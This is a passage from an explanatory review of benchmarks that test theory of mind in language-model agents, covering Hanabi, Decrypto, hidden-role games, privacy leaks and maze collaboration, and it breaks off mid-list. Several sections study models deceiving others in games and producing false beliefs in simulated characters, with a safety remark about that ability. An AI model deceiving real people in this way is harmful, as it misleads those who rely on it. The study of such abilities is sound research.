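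- **Disclosure** is high if agents give the facts they may share to the right people through the right channel.
- **Inquiry** is high if agents ask the right colleague for the information they are missing.
- **Efficiency** is high if agents get the facts they need early in the conversation.
- **Privacy violations** measures serious leaks, so lower is better.

The overall score is the geometric mean of the four scores, with violations reversed, so one very low score pulls it down sharply. The table shows results with a basic prompt, except in the last column, which shows the best overall score under any of four prompts.

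| Model | Disclosure | Inquiry | Efficiency | Violations | Overall | Best overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.98 | 0.08 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.64 | 0.18 | 0.70 | 0.11 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 0.61 | 0.21 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.56 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.54 | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.49 | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
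| GPT-4o | 0.44 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.40 |

Every model is weakest at asking the right colleague. YS and colleagues conclude that models have trouble turning a broad goal into a specific question. This is plausible for GPT-4o, whose agents were slow to get what they needed or never got it. It is less convincing for GPT-5, because the inquiry score doesn't count facts that a colleague volunteers. GPT-5's efficiency of 0.98 means its agents usually got the facts they needed almost at once, so many of the questions they didn't ask would have been pointless.

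Good disclosure also requires less theory of mind because the agent's instructions already specify what it may share and whether to share it privately. Some of the low scores come from more basic mistakes, since DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B sometimes formatted their output incorrectly or addressed messages to names that didn't exist.

One prompt had the model analyse, before every turn, what each colleague knew, wanted and thought of the agent. Another had it keep a running record of these things. Both raised the overall score of all six models, and the running record raised GPT-4o's from 0.15 to 0.40. With the analysis prompt, GPT-4o shared more of what it should (0.52, up from 0.44), and its violation rate fell from 9.2% to 1.9%.

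The gains are smaller when measured against a third prompt, which had the agent check its progress and its secrets step by step without modelling its colleagues. With that prompt, GPT-4o reached 0.28 and GPT-5 reached 0.59, compared with 0.62 for GPT-5 with the best prompt about colleagues. The prompts about colleagues also used an extra call to the model on every turn, and the running record listed which facts the agent still needed. Some of the remaining gain may come from this extra computation and bookkeeping rather than from modelling colleagues.

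### Reading a hint in Hanabi

In Hanabi, the card game that Riemer and colleagues recommended, players can't see their own cards. The team builds five coloured stacks, each running from 1 to 5, and gets a point for every card added to them, up to 25. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or spends a token from a limited supply to tell a teammate about the colours or numbers in that teammate's hand.

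A hint contains very little information by itself. If Anne tells Ben that one of his cards is red, she may want him either to play it or to keep it. Ben has to work out which, and Anne has to predict what he will conclude.

*LLM-HANABI* (Liang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) scores these inferences separately from the game. Whenever Anne gives a hint, she writes down why she gave it and how she expects Ben to understand it. Ben writes down what he thinks she meant. A judge model then gives a first-order score for how well Ben's interpretation matches Anne's actual reason, and a second-order score for how well Anne's prediction matches Ben's interpretation.

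Fourteen models each played in a team of five copies of the same model. DeepSeek-R1 got the best game score, 30.0 on a 100-point scale, which is equivalent to only 7.5 of the 25 cards. It scored 87 on first-order theory of mind and 68 on second-order. Every model scored higher on first-order than on second-order.

Across the models, first-order scores correlated with game scores at 0.76 and second-order scores at 0.58. Liang and colleagues conclude that interpreting a partner correctly matters more for collaboration than higher-order reasoning. But the evidence is weak. Both correlations come from 14 averages, one per model, and a difference of this size could easily be due to chance. The second-order score also depends on two players, since an odd interpretation by Ben makes Anne's prediction look bad. And a generally stronger model is likely to be better at both interpreting hints and playing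 cards, even if interpreting hints well doesn't improve its play.

The game requires much more than theory of mind, as some pairs of models show. For example, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-30b had almost the same theory-of-mind scores (72 and 73 at first order, 53 and 54 at second), but Llama scored 4.1 in the game and Qwen scored 19.6.

Hanabi scores also vary a lot between studies. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models in teams of two to five. The best averaged about 15 to 18 points out of 25, compared with roughly 18 to 23 for experienced human players. DeepSeek-R1 averaged more than 13, far above its 7.5 in Liang and colleagues' five-player games. Ramesh and colleagues also report that DeepSeek-R1 scored 6 in another benchmark's two-player games, compared with 14.2 in their own. Low Hanabi scores may therefore reflect the prompts and the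 rules of the test as much as the model.

One experiment bears more directly on tracking what others know. The standard prompts told each player what its teammates had learned about their own cards. Without this information, agents gave hints that their teammates didn't need. In a harder version, four of the best models had to work out what their teammates knew and keep notes from turn to turn. Average scores fell by about 1.2 points for OpenAI's o3, 2.1 for Grok-3-mini, and 3.7 for o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models also had to keep track of their own cards and the state of the game, so not all of the drop comes from losing track of what teammates knew.

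Ramesh and colleagues also tried cross-play, in which an agent plays with partners different from itself. Replacing one o4-mini agent with the stronger Grok-3-mini raised a team's score by about 1.7 points, so the two models could at least work together. Programs trained only to play Hanabi have scored about 24 out of 25 points with copies of themselves but much worse with unfamiliar partners.

### When thinking further ahead makes things worse

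Two agents can each reason sensibly about the other and still fail to coordinate if neither anticipates how the other will reason. In *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination*, Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) compare this to two drivers who meet on a narrow road and both swerve to the same side.

In their simplest game, two players choose A or B at the same time, for 15 rounds. Each gets 5 points if they choose *differently* and nothing if they choose the same. Mu and colleagues start them off with the same choice and fix how deeply each one reasons:

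- A zero-order agent looks at its partner's last choice and picks the other option.
- A first-order agent assumes that its partner is zero-order and will switch, so it stays where it is.
- A second-order agent assumes that its partner is first-order and will stay, so it switches.

Two zero-order agents therefore both switch in every round, and two first-order agents both stay, so agents of the same order never differ. But a zero-order agent and a first-order agent score in every round, because one switches and the other stays. Mu and colleagues call a pair "aligned" if the two orders are exactly one apart, so two agents of the same order are misaligned.

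They then ran pairs of Llama-3.3-70B agents in this game and in others where the two must avoid blocking each other. The table shows results for the simplest game, a grid-crossing game with a limit of 30 steps, and a version of the cooking game Overcooked with a limit of 100. In the last two columns, fewer steps are better, and a failed attempt counts as the full limit.

| Orders of the two agents | A or B: points out of 75 | Grid: steps | Overcooked: steps |
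|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 30.0 | 100.0 |
| 1 and 1 | 0 | 23.4 | 96.4 |
| 2 and 2 | 0 | 29.7 | 83.5 |
| 0 and 2 | 0 | 28.2 | 95.0 |
| 0 and 1 | 75 | 6.0 | 44.2 |
| 1 and 2 | 75 | 6.1 | 48.9 |

Raising one agent from first to second order turns success into failure if its partner is zero-order, and failure into success if its partner is first-order. So whether deeper reasoning helps depends on the partner's order. Misaligned agents can do worse than two players choosing A or B at random, who would average 37.5 points.

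The A-or-B results follow almost entirely from the rules, so they are weak evidence of how well Llama understands its partner. With only two options, a second-order agent does what a zero-order one does, because both switch after a failure. The test is also narrower than EAST or Hanabi, because both players see the same things and one message saying "I'll take A" would solve the problem. "Order" here means how many steps ahead an agent predicts its partner's choice, not what it thinks its partner knows.

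Mu and colleagues' remedy is an adaptive agent that predicts what a zero-order, a first-order and a second-order partner would each do, tracks which prediction has been right most often, and responds to that one. With partners of fixed order, it scored 70 to 75 points in the A-or-B game. But two adaptive agents playing together scored 0, because both adapted in the same way at the same time. A version that chose between the predictions partly at random scored 68 with a copy of itself, because the randomness eventually led the two agents to act differently.

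Alignment mattered less when Mu and colleagues added a third option, so that two of the three choices would differ from the partner's, and also made the model's answers more random. When agents could see only the partner's last choice, most misaligned pairs scored between 54 and 66 points, while random play would average 50. One aligned pair, a first-order agent with a second-order one, scored 46.5, below four of the five misaligned pairs. Because the researchers made both changes at once, it isn't clear how much each contributed to the difference.

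## What do games with rivals and hidden roles show?

In Hanabi, everyone who hears a hint is on the same side, so clearer hints are better. When a rival is also listening, the speaker has to consider both a teammate and an opponent, who know different things.

### A hint for only one of the listeners

Decrypto is a board game about passing a code in public. Lupu, Willi and Foerster (2025), in *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind*, adapted it for language models. Alice and Bob share four secret words in a fixed order, such as (1) *star*, (2) *jazz*, (3) *thunder* and (4) *plane*. Eve, the eavesdropper, doesn't know the words. Each turn has four steps:

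1. Alice draws a code of three different digits from 1 to 4, such as 2-3-4.
2. She gives one hint per digit, which everybody hears. For 2-3-4 she might say "bass", "Zeus" and "takeoff".
3. Bob and Eve each guess the code separately.
4. Everyone learns the code and both guesses, so Eve now knows that "Zeus" pointed to word 3.

Eve wins once Bob has guessed wrong twice or she has guessed right twice. Alice and Bob win if neither happens within eight turns.

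On the first turn Eve can only guess at random among 24 codes, but she learns from every hint. If the hints for word 3 so far are "lightning" and "Zeus", she will connect any hint about storms with 3, even if she never works out that the word is *thunder*. Alice therefore needs hints that fit the word but don't resemble her earlier hints for it.

She can also use what she knows about Bob. Lupu and colleagues set their readers a puzzle with the four words above and the hints "two", "clone" and "AC/DC". The code is 4-1-3, because a geometric plane has two dimensions, people can "clone" or "star" a project on the code-sharing site GitHub, and AC/DC recorded "Thunderstruck". These hints suit people who read machine-learning papers, and she would need different ones for a Bob with a different background.

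### Why Bob has to think about Eve

Bob's job looks like word matching, but a perfect Bob would also consider how Alice sees Eve. Suppose the hints are "fusion", "Zeus" and "pilot". "Fusion" could mean *star* (nuclear fusion) or *jazz* (jazz fusion), so the code is either 1-3-4 or 2-3-4. The meanings alone don't favour either. But Alice chose the hint knowing that Eve would hear it. Lupu and colleagues express the probability that Bob should give to a code $m$ after hearing hints $u$ as

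$$P_{\text{Bob}}(m \mid u) \propto P_{\text{Lit}}(m \mid u)^{\lambda\beta}\,\big(1 - P_{\text{Eve}}(m \mid u)\big)^{\lambda\varepsilon}$$

$P_{\text{Lit}}$ is the probability based on meanings alone, and $P_{\text{Eve}}$ is the probability that Eve would guess $m$ from these hints. $\beta$ and $\varepsilon$ reflect how much a misunderstanding or an interception would matter on this turn, and $\lambda$ reflects how carefully Alice chooses.

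Suppose Alice has already given several musical hints for *jazz*, so Eve would guess 2-3-4 with a probability of 60% and 1-3-4 with a probability of 20%. If $\lambda$, $\beta$ and $\varepsilon$ are all 1, the weight for *jazz* is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 and the weight for *star* is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. Bob should favour *star* by two to one, because a sensible Alice wouldn't have used "fusion" for *jazz* when Eve could so easily guess the code. This is second-order reasoning, since Bob is thinking about what Alice thinks Eve believes. He doesn't need it on the eighth turn if Eve hasn't cracked a code yet, because a single interception can't lose them the game. In that case, $\varepsilon$ is zero and Bob can ignore Eve.

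Bob could often reach the same answer by following a simple rule, such as "prefer the word whose earlier hints look least like this one", so good guesses don't prove that Bob is thinking about anyone's beliefs.

### People and simple programs did better

Lupu and colleagues also wrote simple players based on word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers so that related words are close together. The program playing Alice picks hints at random from the 16 nouns closest to each secret word, leaving out any closer to another secret word. The program playing Bob matches each hint to the closest secret word, so it makes no mistakes if both programs use the same embedding. These teams outperformed every language-model team in the study, including GPT-4o's, although neither program takes into account what Eve knows.

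Such a pair shares a code, though Lupu and colleagues describe it as sharing perfect theory of mind. The code can fail when players associate words differently. In one embedding, "oil" is the 50th closest word to "fire", while in another it isn't in the top 1,000.

The researchers also recorded ten games in which pairs of people played against Llama 3.1-70B as Eve. They then replayed the games with the same human hints but with a model or program as Bob.

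| Bob | Games won | Average turns (out of 8) |
|---|---|---|
| The original human partner | 40% | 6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking | 17% | 6.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 7% | 5.5 |
| GPT-4o | 3% | 5.2 |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 3% | 4.7 |
| Word embeddings (two versions) | 0% | 2.7 and 3.1 |

The comparison favours the human partners, because each Alice chose her later hints after seeing how her human partner guessed. The 40% win rate also represents only four wins in ten games. The embedding programs played strongly with copies of themselves but lost every game with a human Alice.

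The models were better at eavesdropping than at giving hints. With Claude 3.7 or DeepSeek-R1 as Eve, the human teams would have won only 20% of the games. When the models played against each other, Eve won most of the games.

The study also included a small Llama model that Sclar and colleagues had fine-tuned on ExploreToM stories. As Eve, it cracked an average of 4.0 codes across the ten games, compared with 6.3 for the original model. It also did slightly worse as Bob. The margin of error on the Eve result is wide, but there is no sign that fine-tuning on belief stories helped with the game.

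### Did newer models get worse?

Lupu and colleagues also interrupted the games to ask the models questions about beliefs. One test adapts a children's task with a box of Smarties that turns out to contain pencils. The researchers first asked Eve to guess the four secret words. In a separate prompt, they revealed the words and asked what she had thought they were, and in another they asked what a second eavesdropper would think. They used only turns where her first guess was wrong. The weak version accepts any answer except the true words, while the strong version requires Eve to repeat her first guess exactly.

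Most models did well on the weak version, with Llama 3.1-70B slightly ahead of Claude 3.7 and OpenAI's o1. None scored above 10% on the strong version, but this result is hard to interpret. The three prompts were independent, so Eve had no record of her first guess and had to come up with the same four words again. A second eavesdropper could also reasonably have guessed differently.

The other test gives clearer evidence of a failure. After Alice gave her hints, the researchers asked her to predict Eve's guess. Every model except Llama predicted on nearly every turn that Eve would crack the code, but she did so only about 52% of the time. They predicted this even on the first turn, and even when the prompt stressed that Eve did not know the secret words. These models apparently assumed that Eve knew what they knew. They also failed to act on their predictions, which should have led them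 to choose different hints.

However, Llama's predictions matched Eve's guesses less often than the other models' did. Eve guessed the code correctly about 52% of the time, so a model could get that score by always predicting the correct code, without considering what she knew.

Lupu and colleagues conclude that newer reasoning models are "significantly worse" than older ones at these tasks, but this conclusion rests on one older model, Llama, and mostly on one measure. A lay summary of *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* likens the models' gaps to those of children under five. This fits the results of the test with Alice better than those of the weak Smarties test, which most of the models passed. The newest model in these comparisons, Claude 3.7, came out in early 2025, so the results don't cover the models of late 2026.

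### Games with secret teams

In hidden-role games, unlike in Decrypto, the main challenge is working out whose side each player is on. *AVCORP* (2026) uses a simplified version of one such game, Avalon, with three Good players and two Evil ones. The Evil players know everyone's side, but the Good players know only their own and have to find the Evil ones through discussion. The first side to win three quests wins the game.

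The full game is more demanding. It adds Merlin, a Good player who knows who is Evil, and the Assassin, an Evil player (*AvalonBench*, 2023). If the Good side wins its quests, the Assassin can still win the game for Evil by identifying Merlin. Merlin therefore has to guide the others without revealing to the Assassin how much Merlin knows, which requires second-order reasoning.

A win rate reveals little about how well an agent reasons about what other players know. In an early result from *AvalonBench*, ChatGPT won 22.2% of its games playing Good against simple rule-based Evil bots, while a rule-based Good bot won 38.2%.

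*Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) separately tests two skills that games with hidden roles require: inferring other players' roles from what they say, and changing how they vote. A player could be good at one and bad at the other, so a win doesn't show which skill the player has.

### What the Mindgames rankings measure

*MINDGAMES* (Wang, Thöni and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition at the NeurIPS 2025 conference, in which 76 teams entered 944 agents. (The competition is unrelated to the persuasion task of the same name in *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* by Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025.) The organisers chose four games to test different abilities. The last column gives the share of final-stage games in which at least one player made an invalid move.

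| Game | What players do | Ability it stands for | Games with errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonel Blotto | Two players secretly divide troops among battlefields | Modelling an opponent | 8.5% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma (three players, repeated) | Talk, then privately cooperate or defect | Building trust and spotting betrayal | 0% |
| Codenames | Give a teammate a one-word clue to several words on a board | Working out what a partner means | 38.6% |
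| Secret Mafia | Villagers try to find and vote out the hidden mafia | Deceiving others and detecting deception | 50.3% |

These errors can decide the rankings. The top small agent in Secret Mafia made errors in only 4 of its 130 games, but its opponents made errors in 129, and an opponent's error ended 61 games. When errors cut a top agent's game short, it lasted fewer than three turns on average, compared with the normal 8 to 12. The organisers accept that the Secret Mafia ranking mainly shows which agents survived other agents' mistakes. They think the Codenames ranking reflects a mixture of strategy and rule-following.

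Colonel Blotto and the Prisoner's Dilemma give cleaner rankings, although the 0% is partly an artefact of the software, which replaces an invalid move with "cooperate". These rankings still show only which agents did best against that year's opponents. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on the games with reinforcement learning won across the three games other than Secret Mafia, ahead of entries that simply prompted GPT-5. Another team found that its trained agents had overfitted to particular Blotto allocations and always defected in the Prisoner's Dilemma. To make later comparisons fairer, the organisers have released a fixed set of top agents for new ones to play against.

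The entries also show that adding explicit reasoning about others can make an agent play worse. When one team gave its Secret Mafia agent a step for memory and deduction, its win rate fell from 25% to 16.7%. After the team trained the agent on examples from a stronger model, the same design won 45% of its games.

### Winning without modelling anyone

One entry in *MINDGAMES* won 78.4% of its Blotto games without using a language model to choose its moves. It used a network of 6.8 million parameters, tiny by today's standards, which language models had helped to train. The network may have learned patterns in how opponents divide their troops, much as the simple learner in Rock, Paper, Scissors learned which moves had worked. Neither needs to represent what an opponent believes to learn this way.

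Hidden roles don't remove this problem. Mittal (2026), in *Triadic Werewolf*, notes that when there are only two sides, every clue points to the same hidden side. A model that has learned how guilty people tend to talk can score well without considering what anyone wants. Mittal therefore adds a Jester as a third faction. A jester in such games usually wins by being voted out, so players have to consider why somebody is acting suspiciously.

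Mirakhor (2026) compared wins with agents' reported beliefs in more than 8,700 games of Among Us, using 21 model families. In the game, impostors hide among a crew. The agents report their beliefs at fixed points during the crew's meetings, so the benchmark can measure whether an impostor misled anyone. Ratings based on wins reflected how well crew members detected impostors, but not at all how well impostors deceived them. An impostor's high win rate is therefore poor evidence that it can deceive.

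A player can also understand the others and still lose. Several teams in the Mindgames competition reported that their models were reluctant to lie when playing the mafia. Such an agent might know exactly what the villagers believe and not exploit it. Other models lost track of the game and tried to protect players who were already out. The role matters as well. The mafia start out knowing who is who, while the villagers have to work it out. One team's agent won 88–96% of its games as mafia, but 16% as a villager until improvements to its design raised that to 60%.

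Language models can change people's minds without modeling them, as the title of *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) says. The paper argues that intervening on someone's mind should require understanding how their beliefs cause their actions, not just predicting what they will do. But a persuasive message may work on many people whatever they believe.

### Making a character believe something

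A better test specifies a belief that the agent must produce in someone else and checks whether it succeeds. In the study mentioned in the section on household agents, Slater and colleagues reversed ExploreToM in this way, so that the model controls who sees what. In one example, which resembles the Sally-Anne story, Olivia must end up in the cafeteria believing that a laptop is in the break room when it is actually in reception. The solution is to bring Olivia and the laptop to the break room, send her to the cafeteria, and only then move the laptop to reception.

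Each of the 600 tasks combines one to three such goals, some of them second-order, such as making Olivia believe that Liam believes something. In 160 tasks all the beliefs are true, and in the other 440 at least one is false. Each task also has a matching story with questions, and a model passes only if it answers every question correctly. The table shows the share of tasks passed. The figures for true beliefs are calculated from the differences and variances in the paper.

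| Solver | Producing true beliefs | Producing false beliefs | Answering questions about false beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87.5% | 79.5% | 76.8% |
| People | 89.4% | 54.8% | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64.4% | 47.5% | 80.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 76.9% | 36.4% | 80.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 33.6% | 84.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 85.6% | 0.0% | 7.3% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 88.1% | 0.2% | 10.0% |

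GPT-5's lead over people came entirely from false beliefs; the two did about equally well on true ones. The 40 participants were online workers who had passed two practice tasks, not experts, and only one person attempted each task. They used a drag-and-drop display, which the researchers added after people did unexpectedly badly with text alone.

The two Haiku models did about as well as people at producing true beliefs in others but almost never produced false ones. True beliefs are probably easy to produce by accident, because everyone starts in the same room and a model that does everything in front of everyone will often succeed. To produce a false belief, a model must hide the right event from the right person, so only the false-belief scores are good evidence that a model tracks what others know.

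In a summary published by Prolific, the company that recruited the participants, Slater and colleagues call it "a modest piece of reassurance" about safety that models are worse at producing false beliefs. But the gap seems to reflect how hard the tasks are, not any reluctance to mislead. People have a gap of about 35 points, and GPT-5, the most capable of these models, has a gap of only 8.

Slater and colleagues describe GPT-5 as less consistent than people across the five settings, which include a hospital and a wedding reception. For false beliefs, this inconsistency could be noise, because GPT-5's success rate varied by about 4 points between settings, roughly what chance could produce with 88 tasks in each.

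Sonnet, Opus and Gemini show the familiar gap between answering questions and acting, but GPT-5 does not. It passed 74 tasks only by acting and 62 only by answering, and its failures on the questions barely predicted its failures to act. One possible reason is that an agent can choose the simplest way to produce a belief, while a reader has to follow whatever events the story contains.

This result looks very different from the results on the household tasks, and newer models don't explain the gap. GPT-5.4 came out after GPT-5, yet teams of GPT-5.4 agents almost always failed the hard tasks of Juneja and colleagues. But the tasks differ in several ways. Slater and colleagues' model is told which beliefs to produce, and it directs characters who always obey and never act on their own. It has no partners with private facts and no limit on messages. The researchers also didn't select tasks that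 models had already failed.

GPT-5's success is therefore good evidence against the broad claim that language models can't act on what others believe. The evidence extends to second-order beliefs, which the newer models produced about as easily as first-order ones. Slater and colleagues suspect that other demands cause the failures in more realistic settings. The household results fit that view, but they don't show whether the main obstacle is noticing that a partner lacks a fact or coordinating with partners who have their own plans.

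## What else could explain an agent's success or failure?

A team's score doesn't show whether its agents overlooked what a partner didn't know or noticed it and then planned badly. Van Duijn and colleagues likewise note that when a language model fails to cooperate in a cooperative game, the reason is unclear. Success is ambiguous too, because an agent can win by telling everyone everything.

### Failing for ordinary reasons

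*LLM-Coordination* (Agashe, Fan and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4-turbo and other models of the time in four cooperative games, including Hanabi. The Hanabi agent took two extra steps on each turn. It interpreted its partner's behaviour before choosing a move, then checked the move for fatal mistakes. With both steps, GPT-4-turbo scored 13.3 out of 25. It scored 10.3 without the interpretation step and 4.3 without either, so the check for mistakes made more difference. Without that check, the agents lost all their lives before the end of every game, and someone who saw only the scores might have concluded that they couldn't understand hints.

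One control is to test the component skills separately. Agashe and colleagues took 66 situations from the games and wrote three questions about each: one on the state of the game, one on the partner's intentions or needs, and one on the best next move. GPT-4-turbo answered more than 80% of the questions about the game state correctly, but no model reached 40% on choosing the next move. So understanding the rules wasn't the main problem, though choosing a good move takes planning as well as theory of mind.

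Another control is to give one agent the whole job. Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025), in *The Collaboration Gap*, had 32 models solve small mazes in three ways:

- alone, with a complete map
- alone, with two copies of the map that each hid about half the squares
- with a copy of itself, each holding one of the incomplete maps

The difference between the first two conditions shows whether a model can combine scattered information. About a third of the models did significantly worse with two incomplete maps. Nearly all did worse with a partner than alone, so most of them had trouble with collaboration itself. EnactToM's full-information check is based on similar reasoning but has no equivalent of the second condition.

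Collaboration can go wrong for mundane reasons. In one maze, a Grok-3 agent gave coordinates as row and then column without explaining this, and its partner, also Grok-3, read them as column and then row. A rule about notation would have fixed this without either agent thinking about the other, although it could also be called a failure to consider what a partner knows, since the second agent had no way to tell which order the first one meant.

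Memory is harder to control for. In their standard prompts, Ramesh and colleagues told Hanabi players what their teammates knew. This spared the players from having to remember past hints, but it also gave away what they were supposed to work out. A better control would give players a record of who received which hint and let them infer what their teammates know.

### Succeeding without tracking anyone

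A tight limit on messages stops agents from broadcasting everything, but *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (Shi, Hussing and colleagues, 2026) shows that it can also make perfect reasoners fail. In one example, the better of two actions depends on three coin flips, of which Alice sees two and Bob sees one. They take turns naming the action they currently prefer. Bob's coin is never strong enough evidence to outweigh Alice's choice, so he always repeats it and she learns nothing about his coin. They end up with the worse action a quarter of the time. If they exchange exact probabilities instead, they always reach the better one. Before blaming agents for a low score, a test designer should work out how well ideal agents could do under the same message limit.

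Agents can also succeed through a fixed convention. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) uses a game in which Alice sees either a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which. Alice can turn a light on or leave it off without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal himself. She can also end the game to gain 1 point. A right guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses them 10, while Bob can decline to guess and gain half a point.

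If Alice and Bob had agreed that "on" means cat, they would earn 10 points every time. But they can't agree on anything beforehand, and "on" could just as well mean dog. If Bob is equally likely to read the light either way, his guesses will average zero points. Alice should therefore remove the wall, which guarantees 5 points.

Gemini 3 Pro consistently used "on" for cat, so it did well with a copy of itself and badly with other models. In one game, its partner GPT-5.2 decided that "on" naturally meant dog. Anyone who tested Gemini only with copies of itself could have mistaken this habit for an understanding of its partner.

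Telling GPT-5.2 that its partner was a copy made it worse, even though it could then have asked what it would do in its partner's place. It had been removing the wall about 75% of the time, but now did so only about 5% of the time. In the remaining cases, it turned the light on regardless of which animal it saw, so Bob learned nothing from it. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) reports that knowing that they share an identity helps some models in games where both players should make the same choice. It doesn't help when they should choose differently, because two copies that reason alike tend to pick the same option.

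Hayler and colleagues say that their game can't distinguish poor reasoning about a partner from a failure to notice that no convention exists. Success is also hard to interpret. Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B, nearly always removed the wall, but a risk-averse agent would do the same. When Hayler and colleagues added a general instruction to avoid arbitrary conventions, all the agents they tested took the safe 5 points, but the same instruction made agents too cautious in games where they had time to develop a convention.

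### Copies, strangers and people

The best-known evidence that an agent's success with copies of itself can mislead predates current language models. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) introduced Overcooked-AI, a simplified version of the cooking game Overcooked. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and serve it for 20 points. The researchers trained agents by reinforcement learning in self-play, then paired them with a program that imitated recorded human players.

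The self-play agents did very well with copies of themselves and much worse with the imitation human. Some of that drop was unavoidable, because the imitation human was a weaker cook. To find out how much, Carroll and colleagues trained another agent with the same imitation human and used its score as a "gold standard". The self-play agents fell well short of it, so their partner's lack of skill wasn't the whole explanation.

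The self-play agents' habits were part of the problem. In one kitchen, they used only the top pot, so an agent would stand waiting for soup from it while its partner filled the bottom one. In another, they relied on everyone walking round the kitchen in the same direction and kept colliding with people who went the other way.

The pattern was the same but weaker with 60 real people. Agents trained with a model of human play scored significantly higher overall than the self-play agents, though not in every kitchen. Carroll and colleagues suggest the gap was smaller because people learned to work around the self-play agents' habits. Human partners can therefore make a poor collaborator look better than it is.

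Self-play causes fewer problems in competitive games such as Go, where an opponent's unexpected mistake usually helps the agent, than in cooperative games, where a partner's unexpected mistake hurts both players. But both cooks can see the whole kitchen, so these results are about adapting to a partner's habits rather than tracking what the partner knows.

Agashe and colleagues concluded that language models are robust to unfamiliar partners. In Hanabi, a program trained in self-play averaged 23.7 with a copy of itself, but 11.3 and 8.0 with two versions of an unfamiliar program. GPT-4-turbo averaged 13.7 with a copy of itself, and 15.0 and 12.0 with the same two partners. Each average comes from three games.

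In Overcooked-AI, GPT-4-turbo matched or beat most of the specially trained agents when paired with models that imitate human players. But the paper's figures show that it usually scored lower with these partners than with a copy of itself. The last column gives one score for each of the two starting positions, each from a single game.

| Kitchen | With a copy | With an imitation human |
|---|---|---|
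| Cramped Room | 173 | 160 and 160 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 260 | 180 and 200 |
| Coordination Ring | 140 | 160 and 140 |
| Forced Coordination | 180 | 120 and 80 |
| Counter Circuit | 160 | 140 and 100 |

GPT-4-turbo's partners also differed in skill, so neither its steady Hanabi scores nor its lower Overcooked scores show how well it adapted. Its Hanabi partners came from a training method that scores about 24 in self-play, so they may have made up for its mistakes. The imitation humans in Overcooked played poorly in the last two kitchens. A cross-play score needs a baseline like Carroll and colleagues' gold standard.

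One option is to tell an agent what its partner is about to do. *TOM2VEC* (Sivakumaran, Bansal and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to predict a compressed form of its partner's reasoning. Its average Overcooked score rose from 94.7 to 106.7. An agent given its partner's actual next action and intention scored 117.7, so the training achieved about half the gain that came from being told. The model trained only with copies of itself, but it also improved by 17.3 points when its partner was GPT-5.4, which suggests that it had learned more than a convention that works only between copies.

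A scripted partner follows fixed rules, so its skill doesn't vary and the designer knows exactly what it believes. But it doesn't react as a person would, and an agent that plays with it repeatedly may just learn the script.

### Which member of the team failed?

A team score doesn't show who was responsible for a failure. In the maze with the misread coordinates, the first agent should have explained its notation, and the second could have asked about it. Self-play makes responsibility even harder to assign because changing the model changes every role at once. In *SocialGym* (2026), GPT-5-mini won 89% of its games as the werewolves, the hidden side in a game like Mafia, when it played against other models. When it played against itself, the werewolves won only 37%, probably because GPT-5-mini is also better than most models at catching werewolves.

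Changing one member at a time gives clearer evidence. When Davidson and colleagues paired the strong model o3 with the weaker GPT-4.1-mini, the team scored 0.77 if o3 spoke first and 0.62 if GPT-4.1-mini did, where 1 means every team reached the exit. They also replaced a member partway through. A single opening message from o3 substantially improved the results of two weak agents, even though o3 had seen only half the map. Bringing in o3 later helped less, which suggests that the weak agents struggled largely because of how they began. The opening messages from o3 typically set out a coordinate system and asked for the missing information.

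### Deciding whether to think about the partner

Even a test that identifies the failing agent may not show what it got wrong. An agent can fail at either of Wagner and colleagues' two steps. At the first, deciding whether to model other minds, it can ignore a partner who matters or model others when there is no need to. At the second, it can reason badly about its partner.

Wagner and colleagues note that people who cooperate can often rely on social norms and think little about each other's beliefs, whereas people who compete benefit from deeper reasoning. Someone who looks for hidden motives in a cooperative partner may see threats that aren't there.

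Some interactive tests, like written questions, prompt agents to think about a partner, so the agents don't have to take the first step of recognizing that need themselves. Hayler and colleagues told their agents that they would play with independently developed partners and should choose strategies that would work with them. This was a fair test of whether models can coordinate with strangers, but not of whether they would think to do so without being told. A test of the first step would give agents the same neutral instructions throughout and mix tasks that require thinking about the partner with tasks that don't.

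### A relay task in four versions

A hypothetical task shows how a designer could separate these explanations. Amy and Ben work in an office, and Ben has to put a parcel in a locker downstairs. At ten o'clock their manager announces a new code for the locker room, and at eleven a new locker number. Amy hears both announcements. Ben hears the first but is out of the office for the second. At noon he is downstairs with the parcel, and Amy can message him only one of the two facts. Since he already knows the code, she should send the locker number.

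The designer runs this in four ways:

1. **All facts shared.** Amy and Ben both get the code and the locker number in their instructions, so Ben only has to deliver the parcel.
2. **Private facts.** Two copies of a model play Amy and Ben as described above.
3. **Scripted partner.** A simple program plays Ben. It uses whatever it has heard or read in a message, and otherwise yesterday's code and locker number.
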